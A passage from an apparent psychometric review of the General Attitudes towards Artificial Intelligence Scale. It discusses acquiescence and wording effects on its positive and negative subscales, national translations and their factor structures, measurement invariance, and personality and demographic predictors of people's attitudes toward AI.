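The Positive GAAIS subscale's correlation with optimism is 2.7 times as large as the Negative subscale's, but its correlation with insecurity is only 0.6 times as large. If the two subscales measured the same attitude and differed only in accuracy, the more accurate one would have the higher correlation in every column, by about the same proportion.

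The gap for optimism is wider than in 2019, when optimism's correlation with the Negative subscale was .44. The whole index also accounted for 39% of the variation in Positive scores but only 20% in Negative scores. Worries about AI seem to depend less on a person's general view of technology than hopes do.

The innovativeness and optimism statements are generally favourable to technology, and the discomfort and insecurity statements are unfavourable. Each GAAIS subscale correlated most strongly with the subscales whose statements are favourable or unfavourable like its own. A real difference between hopes and worries would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in how people respond to favourable and unfavourable statements.

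### The item-wording explanation

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, a habit psychologists call acquiescence. This makes their score too high on the Positive subscale and too low on the Negative subscale, where items are reverse-scored. If people differ in this habit, the two subscales will look more separate than the attitudes behind them.

Suppose that people have only one attitude toward AI, and that acquiescence adds something to the Positive score and takes the same amount away from the Negative score. The correlation between the subscales, after correction for random error, is then:

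r = (variance of attitude − variance of acquiescence) / (variance of attitude + variance of acquiescence)

For acquiescence alone to produce the correlation of .49 in Study 1, its variance would have to be about a third of the variance of the attitude. A typical person's habit would then shift every answer by about a third of a point on the five-point scale. That is a strong habit, so acquiescence probably does not explain the whole split between positive and negative attitudes, though it could easily explain part of it. The attention check in the published questionnaire would not catch people who habitually agree, because it asks them to select an agreeing answer.

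Another mechanism involves people with moderate views. Someone lukewarm about AI may disagree both that it is exciting and that it is sinister, because both words are too strong. This person gets a low Positive score and a high Negative score despite having a single, middling attitude.

The design of the GAAIS makes these explanations difficult to rule out. Schepman and Rodway wrote favourable statements about benefits and unfavourable statements about concerns, so a statement's content always determines its direction. The table includes invented examples of the missing combinations.

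| | Favourable to AI | Unfavourable to AI |
|---|---|---|
| About benefits | In the GAAIS: "Artificial Intelligence is exciting." | Missing: "AI has few practical uses." |
| About risks | Missing: "I feel safe when organisations use AI." | In the GAAIS: "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister." |

If hopes and worries are separate attitudes, the statements in each row should group together. If people's answers divide because of wording, the statements in each column should group together. The GAAIS has statements in only two of the four cells, and under either explanation those two sets should form separate factors.

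Repeating the analysis in other languages does not solve the problem, because every faithful translation leaves the same cells empty. *General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, a Hungarian adaptation, supports the two-factor structure and lists similar results from Germany, China, Italy, Korea and Turkey. These results show that the split is common but do not identify its cause.

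### What would separate the two accounts

Researchers can try a bifactor model, in which every statement loads on one general factor and some statements also load on a narrower one, such as a factor for all unfavourable wording. If the general factor accounts for most of the reliable variation, a single attitude is a reasonable summary. The GAAIS factor correlations of .49 and .57 suggest that one general attitude, if it influenced both factors equally, would account for about half of the variance in each, and the rest would be specific to hopes or worries. A bifactor model could not show whether this remainder came from content or wording, because the same eight statements would define both the worry factor and the unfavourable-wording factor.

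Mixing favourable and unfavourable statements within each type of content is more informative. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) did this in *Attitudes towards AI* with the ATTARI-12, a one-dimensional rival to the GAAIS. They argue that the GAAIS subscales "merely cover different poles of the same spectrum", although they call the subscales "acceptance" and "fear", names used in another questionnaire. Their 12 statements cover thoughts, feelings and behaviour, with favourable and unfavourable statements for each. They balanced the two kinds partly so that a tendency to agree would not distort the total.

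Li, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, translated the ATTARI-12 into Chinese and gave it to 920 undergraduates. They split the sample at random and analysed each half. The answers formed two factors, one for the six favourable statements and one for the six unfavourable ones, although Stein and colleagues had designed the scale to measure one attitude. The statements were also supposed to distinguish thoughts, feelings and behaviour, but these were almost identical statistically, with correlations above .98.

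Whether a statement was favourable or unfavourable mattered far more than its content in this sample. This supports the wording explanation, since Stein and colleagues wrote the statements as opposite ends of one scale. The question remains open, though, because thoughts, feelings and behaviour are a different division from benefits and risks. A student who agrees with an unfavourable statement may also have a real negative attitude alongside a positive one, which is how Li and colleagues interpret the two factors.

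Outside evidence is most useful when it does not come from attitude statements. In Study 2, for example, Schepman and Rodway found that older people had lower scores on both subscales, but the standardized coefficient was −.33 for the Positive subscale and −.14 for the Negative. Acquiescence would explain this gap only if older people agreed less with statements of every kind. A simpler explanation is that age affects enthusiasm about AI more than worry. Some personality traits also predicted only one of the subscales. Half of the personality questionnaire's statements were reverse-scored, so a habit of agreeing should largely cancel out. These differences are modest and come from one sample of 300, but wording explains them less easily than it explains the links with the Technology Readiness Index.

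### The same dispute over trust and distrust

Researchers who study trust in AI disagree about a similar question. Some treat trust and distrust as opposite ends of one line, so that high trust means low distrust. Others treat them as separate dimensions, so that a person can have a lot of both or little of either. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, trace the second view to the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who saw trust as calm and distrust as emotionally charged. In this account, trust encourages people to take risks, while distrust leads them to protect themselves. The GAAIS has a similar asymmetry, with usefulness on its positive side and fears on its negative side.

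Scharowski and colleagues tested the questionnaire that researchers most often use to measure trust in AI. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in 2000 for automated systems in general, with seven statements about trust and five about distrust. They found a strong negative correlation between the two sets and concluded that trust and distrust were a single dimension. Some later researchers reverse the distrust statements and calculate one score, while others report separate scores for trust and distrust.

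In the experiment, 1,485 people observed interactions with a trustworthy or untrustworthy chatbot or automated vehicle, then rated their trust. The single-factor model performed poorly, and only a model with separate factors for trust and distrust performed acceptably. An earlier study of automation and a small study of an AI system for valuing property had also suggested that trust and distrust are separate factors.

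The parallel makes it more plausible that people evaluate AI on two dimensions, but it has the same weakness. All the trust statements are favourable and all the distrust statements are unfavourable, so wording could again have produced the split. The experiment also varied how trustworthy the AI was, but a more trustworthy AI should raise trust and lower distrust whether the two are one dimension or separate ones.

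An experiment that tried to change only one dimension would be a better test. Researchers could give one group a story about AI discovering a useful drug, another a story about AI spying on employees, and a third no story. If hopes and worries are separate, the drug story should raise Positive scores more than Negative ones, and the spying story should mainly lower Negative scores. If there is only one attitude and the rest comes from how people habitually answer questionnaires, each story should move both subscales by about the same amount. The study would be fairly cheap to run with the GAAIS.

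### Being torn and being indifferent

Separate positive and negative scores are most useful for people whose combined score would fall in the middle, such as two invented respondents, Leila and Tom. Leila agrees with all 12 positive statements, agrees with four of the negative statements and strongly agrees with the other four. Tom answers "neutral" to everything.

| | Leila | Tom |
|---|---|---|
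| Sum of positive statements (12 to 60) | 48 | 36 |
| Sum of reversed negative statements (8 to 40) | 12 | 24 |
| Total (20 to 100) | 60 | 60 |
| Positive score | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Negative score | 1.50 | 3.00 |

Leila and Tom have the same total score, but Leila is torn and Tom is indifferent. Leila might welcome AI in her hospital and also campaign for strict limits on surveillance, while Tom might do neither.

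The two scores can also give a rough measure of ambivalence. A common formula averages a person's positive and unreversed negative scores, then subtracts the gap between them. Leila's positive answers average 4 and her unreversed negative answers average 4.5, so her ambivalence is 4.25 − 0.5 = 3.75. Tom's is 3 − 0 = 3. Someone who strongly agrees with every positive statement and strongly disagrees with every negative one would score 3 − 4 = −1.

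Many people in the UK samples seem to like what AI offers and also worry about it, at least a little. In Study 1, the average answer was 4.10 to the statement that AI is exciting and 3.33 to the statement that it is used to spy on people, both on the agreeing side of neutral. If the two subscale scores followed a bell curve, about a third of respondents would have scored above the midpoint on the Positive subscale and below it on the Negative, which means they were favourable about the benefits but worried. That share depends heavily on which statements are in the scale. Schepman and Rodway (2024), in *The measurement of attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a two-dimensional scale because it captures this ambivalence best.

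The wording problem also affects this formula. A person who agrees with every statement out of habit gives the same answers as one who has truly mixed feelings, so the formula would classify both as ambivalent. Researchers could distinguish them by including statements on unrelated topics, such as food or sport. People who agree with most of those as well are probably agreeing out of habit.

### Should anyone report a single total?

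A total score would hide the difference between Leila and Tom, which is a good reason to follow Schepman and Rodway's advice against using one. It would also give more weight to the positive subscale, which has 12 statements to the negative subscale's 8.

Stein and colleagues would reply that a single score is simpler to use and interpret, and that it loses little if hopes and worries are opposite ends of one scale. This argument is reasonable where the two are closely related. In the UK samples, where they correlate at .40 to .48, a total would at least reflect a general leaning for or against AI. In some other samples, the two are so weakly related that a total would reflect hardly any such leaning.

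Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of nurses' AI use intention formation in Sichuan, Yunnan, and Beijing*, surveyed 878 Chinese nurses and added each nurse's 20 answers into a total between 20 and 100, which averaged 69.33. Alpha was .952 for the positive statements, .955 for the negative ones and .903 for all 20. A longer scale should normally have a higher alpha than its parts, so the .903 is less reassuring than it looks.

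By the formula for alpha, a value of .903 for 20 statements implies an average correlation of about .32 across all 190 pairs. Within the subscales, the average correlation must have been about .62 for the positive statements and .73 for the negative ones. The correlations of these 94 pairs add up to about the total for all 190, so the other 96 pairs, each linking a positive statement with a negative one, must have averaged about zero. The same calculation for Study 1 in the UK gives an average of about .17 for these mixed pairs.

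*Artificial Intelligence Attitudes and Time Management Among Undergraduate Nursing Students* (2026), a Turkish study, shows a similar pattern. Its alphas of .873, .860 and .834 imply an average correlation of about .02 between positive and negative statements. The Turkish version lists 12 positive statements and then 8 negative ones, whereas Schepman and Rodway mixed them. If the students saw them in that order, they may have answered each block in a set pattern, which would make the subscales look more consistent and more separate than they are.

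A total score is hard to interpret when its two parts are unrelated. A nurse with a total of 69 could have a mean Positive score anywhere from 2.42 to 5.00. Zeng and colleagues found a correlation of .549 between the total and self-rated AI literacy, but the total cannot show whether nurses who rated their knowledge highly saw more benefits, had fewer worries or both.

A total score can also hide differences that cancel out. Nurses with professional AI training averaged 68.94 and those with no training averaged 69.35, a difference well within chance. Training may have had no connection with their attitudes, or trained nurses could have been more enthusiastic and more worried about AI, which would have left their average total about the same.

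## Does the scale work in other languages and countries?

Researchers have translated the GAAIS into about a dozen languages. In a new language, the statements may no longer group together as they did in the original. Even if they do, the translation can shift people's answers, so that two people with the same attitude get different scores in different countries. The national validation studies mostly address the first problem.

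Translators usually put the statements into the new language, and someone else translates them back into English so the team can compare the two English texts. Arees, Guntín and colleagues (2025), in *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, followed this procedure and had a committee of experts review the Spanish text. Azman, Rasudin and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Bahasa Malaysia version of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, also tested their Malay version on a small group of academics. For the Japanese version, *GAAIS-J* (2025), the translators put meaning ahead of literal wording.

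Back-translation can miss problems, because a clumsy literal translation often turns back into perfect English. Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025) therefore abandoned it when they translated another AI attitude scale into Polish. Instead, two translators worked independently, and the team then agreed on the best version.

The table compares five translations with the first UK confirmatory study. Arrows show the values before and after the researchers changed the model.

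| Version | Respondents | Items kept | CFI | RMSEA | Alpha, Positive / Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (UK) | 304 paid online participants | 20 | .987 | .032 | .88 / .82 |
| Spanish | 644 volunteers, mostly reached through social networks | 16 | .851 → .926 | .082 → .069 | .84 / .81 |
| Hungarian | 704 university volunteers, 79% women | 20 | .951 | .058 | .85 / .81 |
| Italian | 236 students and people they recruited | 20 | .865 → .907 | .077 → .064 | .85 / .85 |
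| Japanese | 3,689 members of a survey company's panel | 19 | .884 → .943 | .082 → .061 | .92 for all items |
| Malay | 116 academics, chosen at random on one health campus | 14 | .924 → .947 | .087 → .073 | .90 / .89 |

The Malay starting values are for the 14 remaining items, so they flatter that version.

The UK version seems to fit far better than the others, but part of the gap comes from the choice of statistical method. The UK and Hungarian values both come from diagonally weighted least squares, which makes fit indices less sensitive to errors. The Hungarian adaptation, *General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, also reports an analysis of the same answers with a related method. With that method, the CFI fell from .951 to .892 and the RMSEA rose from .058 to .099, which would change the verdict from good to poor. The countries therefore cannot be ranked by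 fit.

Comparing models within a single study is safer than comparing them across studies, and in those comparisons the two-factor model fit much better than the one-factor model, which had a CFI of only .630 in Spain and .591 in Italy.

### The Spanish version

Arees and colleagues collected responses between February and December 2024 through an online form, and asked participants to share the link. The respondents were 33 years old on average, 65% had a university education, and 21% worked or studied in a field related to computing, so they were probably more familiar with AI than most people in Spain.

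The original 20-item model fitted poorly, with a CFI of .851 and an RMSEA of .082. Arees and colleagues removed four statements with loadings below .40:

- Organisations use AI unethically (item 3).
- The respondent is impressed by what AI can do (item 5).
- AI systems make many errors (item 6).
- An AI agent would be better than an employee in many routine jobs (item 13).

They also let the errors of three pairs of items correlate, which allows the two statements in each pair to have something in common besides the factor. The statements in one pair, that AI can help people feel happier and that it can improve their wellbeing, are close in meaning. The second pair links using AI in daily life with using it at work, and the third links AI taking control with AI being dangerous. After these changes, the CFI was .926 and the RMSEA .069. The remaining loadings ranged from .485 to .786.

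Arees and colleagues argue that the remaining statements express much the same attitudes as the four they removed. This is reasonable for the "impressed" statement, since the statement that AI is exciting remains. But none of the remaining statements is about whether AI makes mistakes, so the Spanish version no longer measures that concern.

The researchers then calculated the average variance extracted, which is the average of the squared loadings on a factor. It was .413 for the Positive subscale and .472 for the Negative subscale, both below the usual minimum of .50. On average, the Positive factor explains 41% of the variation in the answers to a statement in its subscale, and the other 59% is random error or specific to that statement.

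The Positive subscale's alpha is still good because averaging ten statements makes up for the weakness of each one. A low average variance extracted is also hard to avoid in a scale that covers work, society and personal feelings. The researchers could raise the figure by asking nearly the same question several times, but the scale would then cover less.

The square roots of the two values, .643 and .687, are both higher than the correlation of .480 between the factors, so the factors are distinct by this common test. However, Arees and colleagues acknowledge that the unfavourable wording of the Negative statements may have created an artificial factor.

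They also compared the scale with the Attitude towards Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI), a five-item questionnaire that measures acceptance and fear. The correlations were:

| | ATAI Acceptance | ATAI Fear (reversed) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive subscale | .657 | .368 |
| Negative subscale | .460 | .800 |

The matching subscales correlate most strongly, Negative with Fear and Positive with Acceptance. Because the Negative subscale has an alpha of .81, it could correlate at no more than about .90 with even a perfectly reliable measure of fear, so its correlation of .80 with Fear suggests that the two measure almost the same thing. The Positive subscale and Acceptance overlap less.

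### The Hungarian version

The Hungarian researchers recruited students and other members of a university community through an advertisement. Most were women, and the average age was 28. Unlike Arees and colleagues, they kept all 20 statements so that their version would match the original, even though three of them loaded poorly:

- AI systems make many errors (.13).
- AI systems can perform better than humans (.24).
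- Organisations use AI unethically (.32).

A loading of .13 means that the factor accounts for less than 2% of the variation in answers to the statement about errors. That statement makes up one-eighth of the Negative score but adds little to it except noise.

The researchers conclude that how often people use AI in daily life is the strongest predictor of both subscales, but their correlations support this only for the Positive subscale. After they controlled for sex and age, frequency of use correlated at .48 with Positive scores and −.14 with Negative scores. They did not reverse-score the Negative statements, so a higher Negative score means more worry.

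Several psychological traits correlated more strongly with worry than AI use did. The highest correlation was .30, for a group of traits that includes suspiciousness and magical thinking. Obsessive internet use correlated at .29, disorganised behaviour at .24, anxiety at .19 and a clear sense of oneself at −.19. These differences are modest, and the figures for AI use include only 260 of the 704 participants. Frequent users like AI more, but the study provides little evidence that they worry much less.

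The question about AI use also came immediately before the GAAIS, so people who had just said they used AI every day may have felt some pressure to be consistent and rate it favourably.

### Other translations

The scale has two Italian translations, so papers that use "the Italian GAAIS" should specify which one. Cicero et al. (2025) kept all 20 statements, but their model fit acceptably only after they let the errors of two pairs of statements correlate. Sacco, Manzi and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the general attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, worked with Schepman and Rodway on a separate translation and tested it on samples of 205 and 121 adults. In these samples, people who were generally willing to accept information from others were more forgiving of AI's drawbacks, while people who distrusted their sources were more sceptical.

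Studies in China also use different versions of the scale. Huang and colleagues made a Chinese version with 15 statements, eight positive and seven negative. *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* used this version and reported alphas between .833 and .875. Zeng and colleagues surveyed nurses with all 20 statements, so their average Positive score comes from 12 statements instead of eight.

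Kaya and colleagues, including Schepman and Rodway, found two factors in Turkey and reported alphas of .82 and .84. They suggested that religious values and limited public knowledge of how AI works might influence attitudes there. Seo and Ahn validated a version for nursing students in Korea in 2022. Arees and colleagues cite a short form that Bergdahl and colleagues used in several European countries in 2023. That form appeared three years before the Short GAAIS-10, so scores from the two should not be treated as interchangeable.

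The most consistent finding across countries is that both subscales are reliable. A meta-analysis by Şahin and Yıldırım, which Arees and colleagues cite, combined 19 studies from Asia, Europe and the Americas and found an average alpha of .863 for the Positive subscale and .828 for the Negative one, close to the original UK values.

Few studies have given the scale to the same people twice. In Iran, *Psychometric Properties of the General Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Sadri Damirchi, Abbasi and colleagues, 2025) found correlations of .69 and .74 between the first and second sets of scores. The scores were fairly stable, though some people's must have changed a good deal.

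The most detailed test of stability comes from Australia. *Assessing the Psychometric Properties of Two Instruments Measuring Attitudes Towards AI*, a May 2026 conference abstract by Vo, Chen and Woode, describes a 2023 survey of 1,076 adults, 426 of whom were questioned again six months later. The researchers confirmed the two factors, and adjusting the model improved its fit. They measured stability only in people whose attitudes to AI had not changed. Even then, stability was strong for just 12 of the 20 statements. The other eight may be more sensitive to mood, recent news or how people happen to read them, which is a good reason to report subscale averages rather than single statements.

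### Which statements fail repeatedly

The next table shows how six statements performed in four countries. The numbers are loadings in the model with all 20 statements, and "dropped" means the researchers removed the statement.

| Statement | Spain | Hungary | Japan | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations use AI unethically | dropped | .32 | .17, dropped | .33, dropped |
| AI systems make many errors | dropped | .13 | kept | .40, dropped |
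| AI would be better than an employee in routine jobs | dropped | .44 | kept | .20, dropped |
| AI systems can perform better than humans | kept | .24 | kept | .64 |
| Prefers AI to a human for routine transactions | kept | .49 | kept | .14, dropped |
| Impressed by what AI can do | dropped | .50 | kept | .75 |

The statement about errors was already weak in English, loading at only about .31 to .37 in the UK, but Schepman and Rodway kept it. It probably loaded weakly because it describes a fact about AI more than a feeling about it. An enthusiast who uses a chatbot every day sees many mistakes and may agree as readily as someone who dislikes AI. People who expect AI to take control of humanity may disagree, since they presumably think it is rather competent.

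The statement about unethical use did even worse, with a low loading in all four countries. The Japanese researchers suggest that people in Japan trust institutions more than people in Western countries do, and that answers to this statement reflect trust in organisations more than attitudes toward AI. The second point is convincing, but the first doesn't easily explain the low loadings in Spain, Hungary and Malaysia. A simpler explanation is that the statement measures trust in organisations in every country, since someone can like AI and distrust the companies that sell it.

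In both Spain and Hungary, answers to these two statements also varied less than answers to any other negative statement. A statement that most people answer similarly does little to distinguish those who worry from those who don't.

Two of the weak positive statements compare AI with human workers. Someone may agree that AI would be better than an employee because they welcome AI, or because they expect to lose their job to it. Cicero et al. found that this statement and the one about AI outperforming humans were related beyond what the Positive factor explained. They found the same for the statements about errors and unethical use. These four statements may therefore belong to two smaller topics that the two main factors do not capture well: AI's performance compared with people's, and AI's conduct and reliability.

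The "Impressed" item failed only in Spain, where 574 of the 644 respondents agreed with it and 402 chose the strongest answer. When nearly everyone agrees with a statement, it cannot distinguish enthusiastic people from lukewarm ones.

The statements kept in each version also depended on the researchers' cutoff for factor loadings. Azman and colleagues required a loading of at least .50 for the Malay version, whereas Arees and colleagues required at least .40 for the Spanish version. With the Spanish cutoff, the Malay version would have kept two more statements, about using AI in one's own job (.401) and AI helping people feel happier (.456).

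### Changes made after seeing the data

Improving a model and then testing it on the same people makes its fit look better than it is. With 20 statements, there are 190 pairs whose errors could correlate. Even if the original model were exactly right, about ten of these correlations would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Adding the largest ones to the model will always improve the fit, but some of the improvement will disappear in the next sample.

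The pairs of statements that researchers linked in their models differ between countries. Azman and colleagues linked the statement that AI has many beneficial applications with the one about being impressed, which no other team reports doing. The Japanese researchers name two pairs, but their model's degrees of freedom imply six. Only one named pair appears in two countries, Spain and Japan. It links interest in using AI in daily life with wanting to use it at work. That link is probably real, but the others need confirmation.

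Arees and colleagues chose their changes to the model using all 644 people in their sample, then split the sample into two halves of 322. The modified model fitted both halves about equally well, with CFIs of .921 and .916, but neither half was an independent test of the changes. A stricter test would have chosen the changes in one half and tried them on the other. The Hungarian researchers likewise ran their exploratory and confirmatory analyses on the same answers.

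Some teams already had the data for a better test. The Japanese sample of 3,689 was large enough to divide several times. Cicero et al. recruited a second group of 177 people to compare the scale with other measures, but did not use it to recheck the modified structure, although by their own calculation 147 people would have been enough. Schepman and Rodway tested the Short GAAIS-10 on a new sample, which is a safer approach.

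New samples should also be more varied. Most respondents in these studies were volunteers, and many were students, women or university staff. The Japanese sample is the main exception, with an average age of 52 and more men than women, but the researchers had to discard about a third of the 5,575 responses for failing attention checks.

A narrow sample can distort a factor analysis as well as an average. If students mostly hold similar views about AI, the correlations between statements shrink, and some statements will look weaker than they would in the whole population. The statement "AI in my own job", for instance, may have failed among Malaysian academics more because of the nature of academic work than because of the Malay translation.

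### Comparing men and women

Measurement invariance between men and women has the best support. Arees and colleagues tested the usual three steps and added a fourth, strict invariance, which also requires each statement to have the same amount of error for men and women. Researchers usually accept a step if the CFI falls by no more than .010.

| Requirement | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Same factors | .947 | .071 |
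| Same loadings | .951 | .066 |
| Same intercepts | .944 | .064 |
| Same error variances | .946 | .061 |

The largest fall was .007, so a difference between the average scores of Spanish men and women probably reflects a difference in attitude. The Hungarian researchers found changes of only .001 at each step up to equal intercepts, but their sample had about 150 men, so they could have missed small differences.

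Invariance also does not mean that the statements are good. A statement that loads at .13 among both men and women passes the test.

### Comparing countries

None of these national validation studies tests whether the GAAIS works the same way in two countries. Cicero et al. call for such a test, the Japanese researchers plan one, and the Hungarian researchers are preparing a study with data from several countries. *Factorial Structure and Measurement Invariance of the General Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence Scale* (AlShamrani, 2025) examines invariance, but only among students at one university in Saudi Arabia.

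The closest evidence comes from a different questionnaire, the AIAS-4, which consists of four favourable statements about AI. Talik and colleagues tested it with 511 people in Poland, 230 in the UK and 300 in the USA, and found the same single factor in all three countries. The loadings were equal across countries only after the researchers exempted one statement, that AI technology is positive for humanity. When they also required equal intercepts, the CFI fell by .025 and the RMSEA rose by .06, well beyond the usual limits of .010 and .015.

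People with the same attitude therefore gave different answers in different countries. Translation may be one cause. Timing may be another, because the British and American answers came from the scale's original validation and the Polish ones from a later survey. The GAAIS is unlikely to pass the same test easily, because it has five times as many statements, some with emotional words such as "sinister" that are hard to translate exactly.

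Without such a test, researchers cannot tell what a difference between two countries' average scores means. The British workers in the 2019 study averaged 3.60 on the Positive subscale and the Hungarian sample averaged 3.26. Britons might be more positive about AI, but the gap could equally come from the translation, the different years or the difference between workers and students.

The choice of statements alone can produce a gap of that size. The table shows the Hungarian participants' Positive score recalculated from their average answers to the statements that the Spanish and Malay versions kept.

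| Statements used | Positive score of the same Hungarian sample |
|---|---|
| All 12 | 3.26 |
| The 10 in the Spanish version | 3.14 |
| The 8 in the Malay version | 3.45 |

The same people's answers give a score .31 higher with the Malay selection of statements than with the Spanish one, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Azman and colleagues removed some of the statements that people find hardest to agree with, such as preferring AI to a human for routine transactions, while Arees and colleagues removed two that this sample found easier to agree with.

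Without this test, researchers also can't justify pooling several languages into one average, or using British averages to decide whether someone in Japan is unusually worried. Studies within one language are easier to trust because everyone reads the same statements. Comparing correlations between countries, such as the link between AI use and Positive scores, requires equal loadings but not equal intercepts. Even equal loadings are doubtful for the full scale, because the statement about unethical use loads at .17 in Japan and .32 in Hungary.

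## What do the scores predict?

In the second of their 2021 studies, Schepman and Rodway asked what kind of person likes AI. They had 300 UK adults complete the GAAIS and then three other questionnaires. These measured the "Big Five" (the broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality), distrust of corporations (with statements such as "Corporations are driven by greed"), and trust in people in general.

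The table shows the standardized coefficients from a multiple regression for each subscale. Each coefficient is the expected change in the score, in standard deviations, when a predictor rises by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. On the Negative subscale, a minus sign means that a higher value of the predictor goes with more worry.

| Predictor | Positive | Negative |
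|---|---|---|
| Age | −.332* | −.141* |
| Being female | −.136* | −.106 |
| Education | .041 | −.021 |
| Computer expertise (self-rated) | .173* | .152* |
| Extraversion | −.220* | −.207* |
| Agreeableness | −.006 | .125* |
| Conscientiousness | .039 | .176* |
| Negative emotionality (neuroticism) | −.096 | .036 |
| Open-mindedness | .102 | .048 |
| Distrust of corporations | −.164* | −.315* |
| General trust in people | .159* | .068 |

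Distrust of corporations was the strongest predictor of worry. Someone one standard deviation more distrustful than average would score about 0.22 points lower on the Negative subscale, where lower scores mean more worry. Part of this link comes from the scale's content, because two of the eight negative statements concern what organisations do with AI (unethical use and spying). But distrustful people also saw fewer benefits in AI, which this overlap can't explain because the positive statements don't mention corporate conduct.

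General trust predicted only the Positive subscale. Schepman and Rodway suggest that people may credit AI's benefits partly to individuals and blame its drawbacks on corporations, but the evidence for this is weak. The two coefficients for general trust differ by only about one standard error, which could easily be chance, although those for corporate distrust differ by more than two standard errors.

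The full models explained 24.1% of the variance in Positive scores and 22.3% in Negative scores. The researchers added the predictors in three groups, and the groups contributed very different amounts:

| Predictors | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, education and computer expertise | 14.3% | 2.5% |
| Adding personality | +4.5 | +9.9 |
| Adding the two trust measures | +5.2 | +9.9 |

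The paper prints the two additions for the Positive subscale as 0.45 and 0.52, but the total shows that the decimal point is misplaced. Enthusiasm about AI depended mostly on age and computer expertise, whereas worry depended on temperament and trust. After a standard correction for the variance that any model with 11 predictors would explain by chance, the shares of variance explained fall to about 21% and 19%, so roughly four-fifths of the differences between people remain unexplained.

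### Do introverts like AI because it replaces people?

Introverts scored higher on both subscales, the result that attracted most attention. Schepman and Rodway had considered reasons for either outcome. Extraverts might like AI because they enjoy showing off new technology, as earlier studies of smartphones and social apps suggested. Introverts might like it because, like self-service checkouts, it lets them avoid people. After seeing the data, the researchers favoured the second explanation and added that introverts might therefore forgive AI's drawbacks too.

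The study did not test this explanation, because it had no question about whether participants wanted less human contact. One positive statement comes close, about preferring AI to a human for routine transactions. If introverts agreed more with this statement but answered the others like everyone else, the finding would be weak evidence about their attitudes toward AI in general.

A rough calculation shows that this statement alone cannot explain the correlation. It is one of 12, and its answers had a standard deviation of 1.29, compared with .60 for the whole subscale. If extraversion had a correlation of −1 with this statement and 0 with the other 11, its correlation with the subscale would be −1 × (1.29 / 12) / .60, or about −.18. The actual coefficient was −.22, so introverts must also have answered other statements more favourably.

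A habit of agreeing cannot explain the result either, because extraverts scored lower on both subscales. The introverts in this sample probably viewed AI more favourably, but avoiding people does not obviously explain why they worried less about AI taking control. A better test would compare how introverts respond to statements about AI replacing people and to statements about other topics, such as economic opportunities.

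### Which personality findings hold up

More seriously, later studies have not found the same thing. *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* covers 253 students in Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu, who answered the Chinese GAAIS and a 60-item Big Five questionnaire in 2025. *GAAIS-J* reports correlations for the 3,689 Japanese panel members. The table compares both studies' results with the UK results, although the UK figures are regression coefficients and the others are simple correlations.

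| Trait | UK, Positive | China, Positive | Japan, Positive | UK, Negative | China, Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −.22 | −.03 | .09 | −.21 | .01 |
| Agreeableness | −.01 | .19 | .21 | .13 | .33 |
| Conscientiousness | .04 | −.21 | .30 | .18 | .00 |
| Neuroticism | −.10 | −.04 | −.17 | .04 | −.26 |
| Openness | .10 | .37 | .30 | .05 | .25 |

The table leaves out the Japanese Negative scores because their direction is unclear. People who distrusted AI scored lower on that subscale (−.367), which makes sense only if a high score means few concerns. Yet the Japanese researchers interpret its other correlations as if a high score meant many concerns.

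Extraversion was not linked to either subscale in China, and in Japan extraverts were very slightly more positive. The Chinese sample was large enough that a true correlation of −.2 is unlikely. The Chinese researchers also list earlier null results, including a Turkish study that Schepman and Rodway co-wrote.

Studies using other questionnaires agree. *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education*, also about Chinese medical students, reports no link between extraversion and any area of attitudes. In *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, a study of attitudes to ChatGPT, extraverted women were less likely to see the chatbot as a danger to humanity, and extraverted Serbian men were more likely to see it as a learning tool.

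The finding about introverts may apply only to one sample or period. In 2021, Schepman and Rodway could reasonably argue that AI offered extraverts little social attention because it worked out of sight. People now talk to AI and about it. But the later samples also differ in country, age and occupation, so these studies cannot show whether chatbots changed the relationship between introversion and attitudes toward AI.

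Agreeable people were more forgiving of AI's drawbacks in both the UK and China. No other UK personality result clearly reappeared in China. Conscientiousness was associated with less enthusiasm for AI among Chinese students but more among Japanese adults. Openness had no significant effect in the UK but was among the strongest correlates of Positive scores in both later studies.

Age has not predicted scores consistently either. It had the largest coefficient in the UK study, but its correlation with Positive scores was −.01 in Japan and slightly positive in Hungary. Older people who join online panels may be unusually comfortable with technology, and the Hungarian participants all belonged to a university community. The modest gender gap on the Positive subscale is more consistent, with men scoring higher in the UK, Japan and Hungary. Men also scored higher among the medical students in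 China and in the Turkish study *Determinants of medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, though both differences fell just short of significance.

None of these later studies measured distrust of corporations, so the strongest UK predictor of worry still needs a replication.

### Do the scores predict behaviour?

All of these results, like the links between GAAIS scores and comfort with particular applications, compare people's answers on one measure with their answers on another. The evidence on AI use is also mostly self-reported. In Japan, Positive scores correlated at .31 with how often people said they used generative AI each week. The Turkish medical students who said they used AI in daily life scored higher on the Positive subscale, but not significantly higher on the Negative one.

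People do not report their own AI use very accurately. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), researchers asked one group whether they would rather complete a set of tasks alone or with an AI model, and recorded whether another group used AI on such tasks. The second group used AI more often than the first group's stated preferences suggested. The Japanese researchers call for checking the GAAIS against usage logs.

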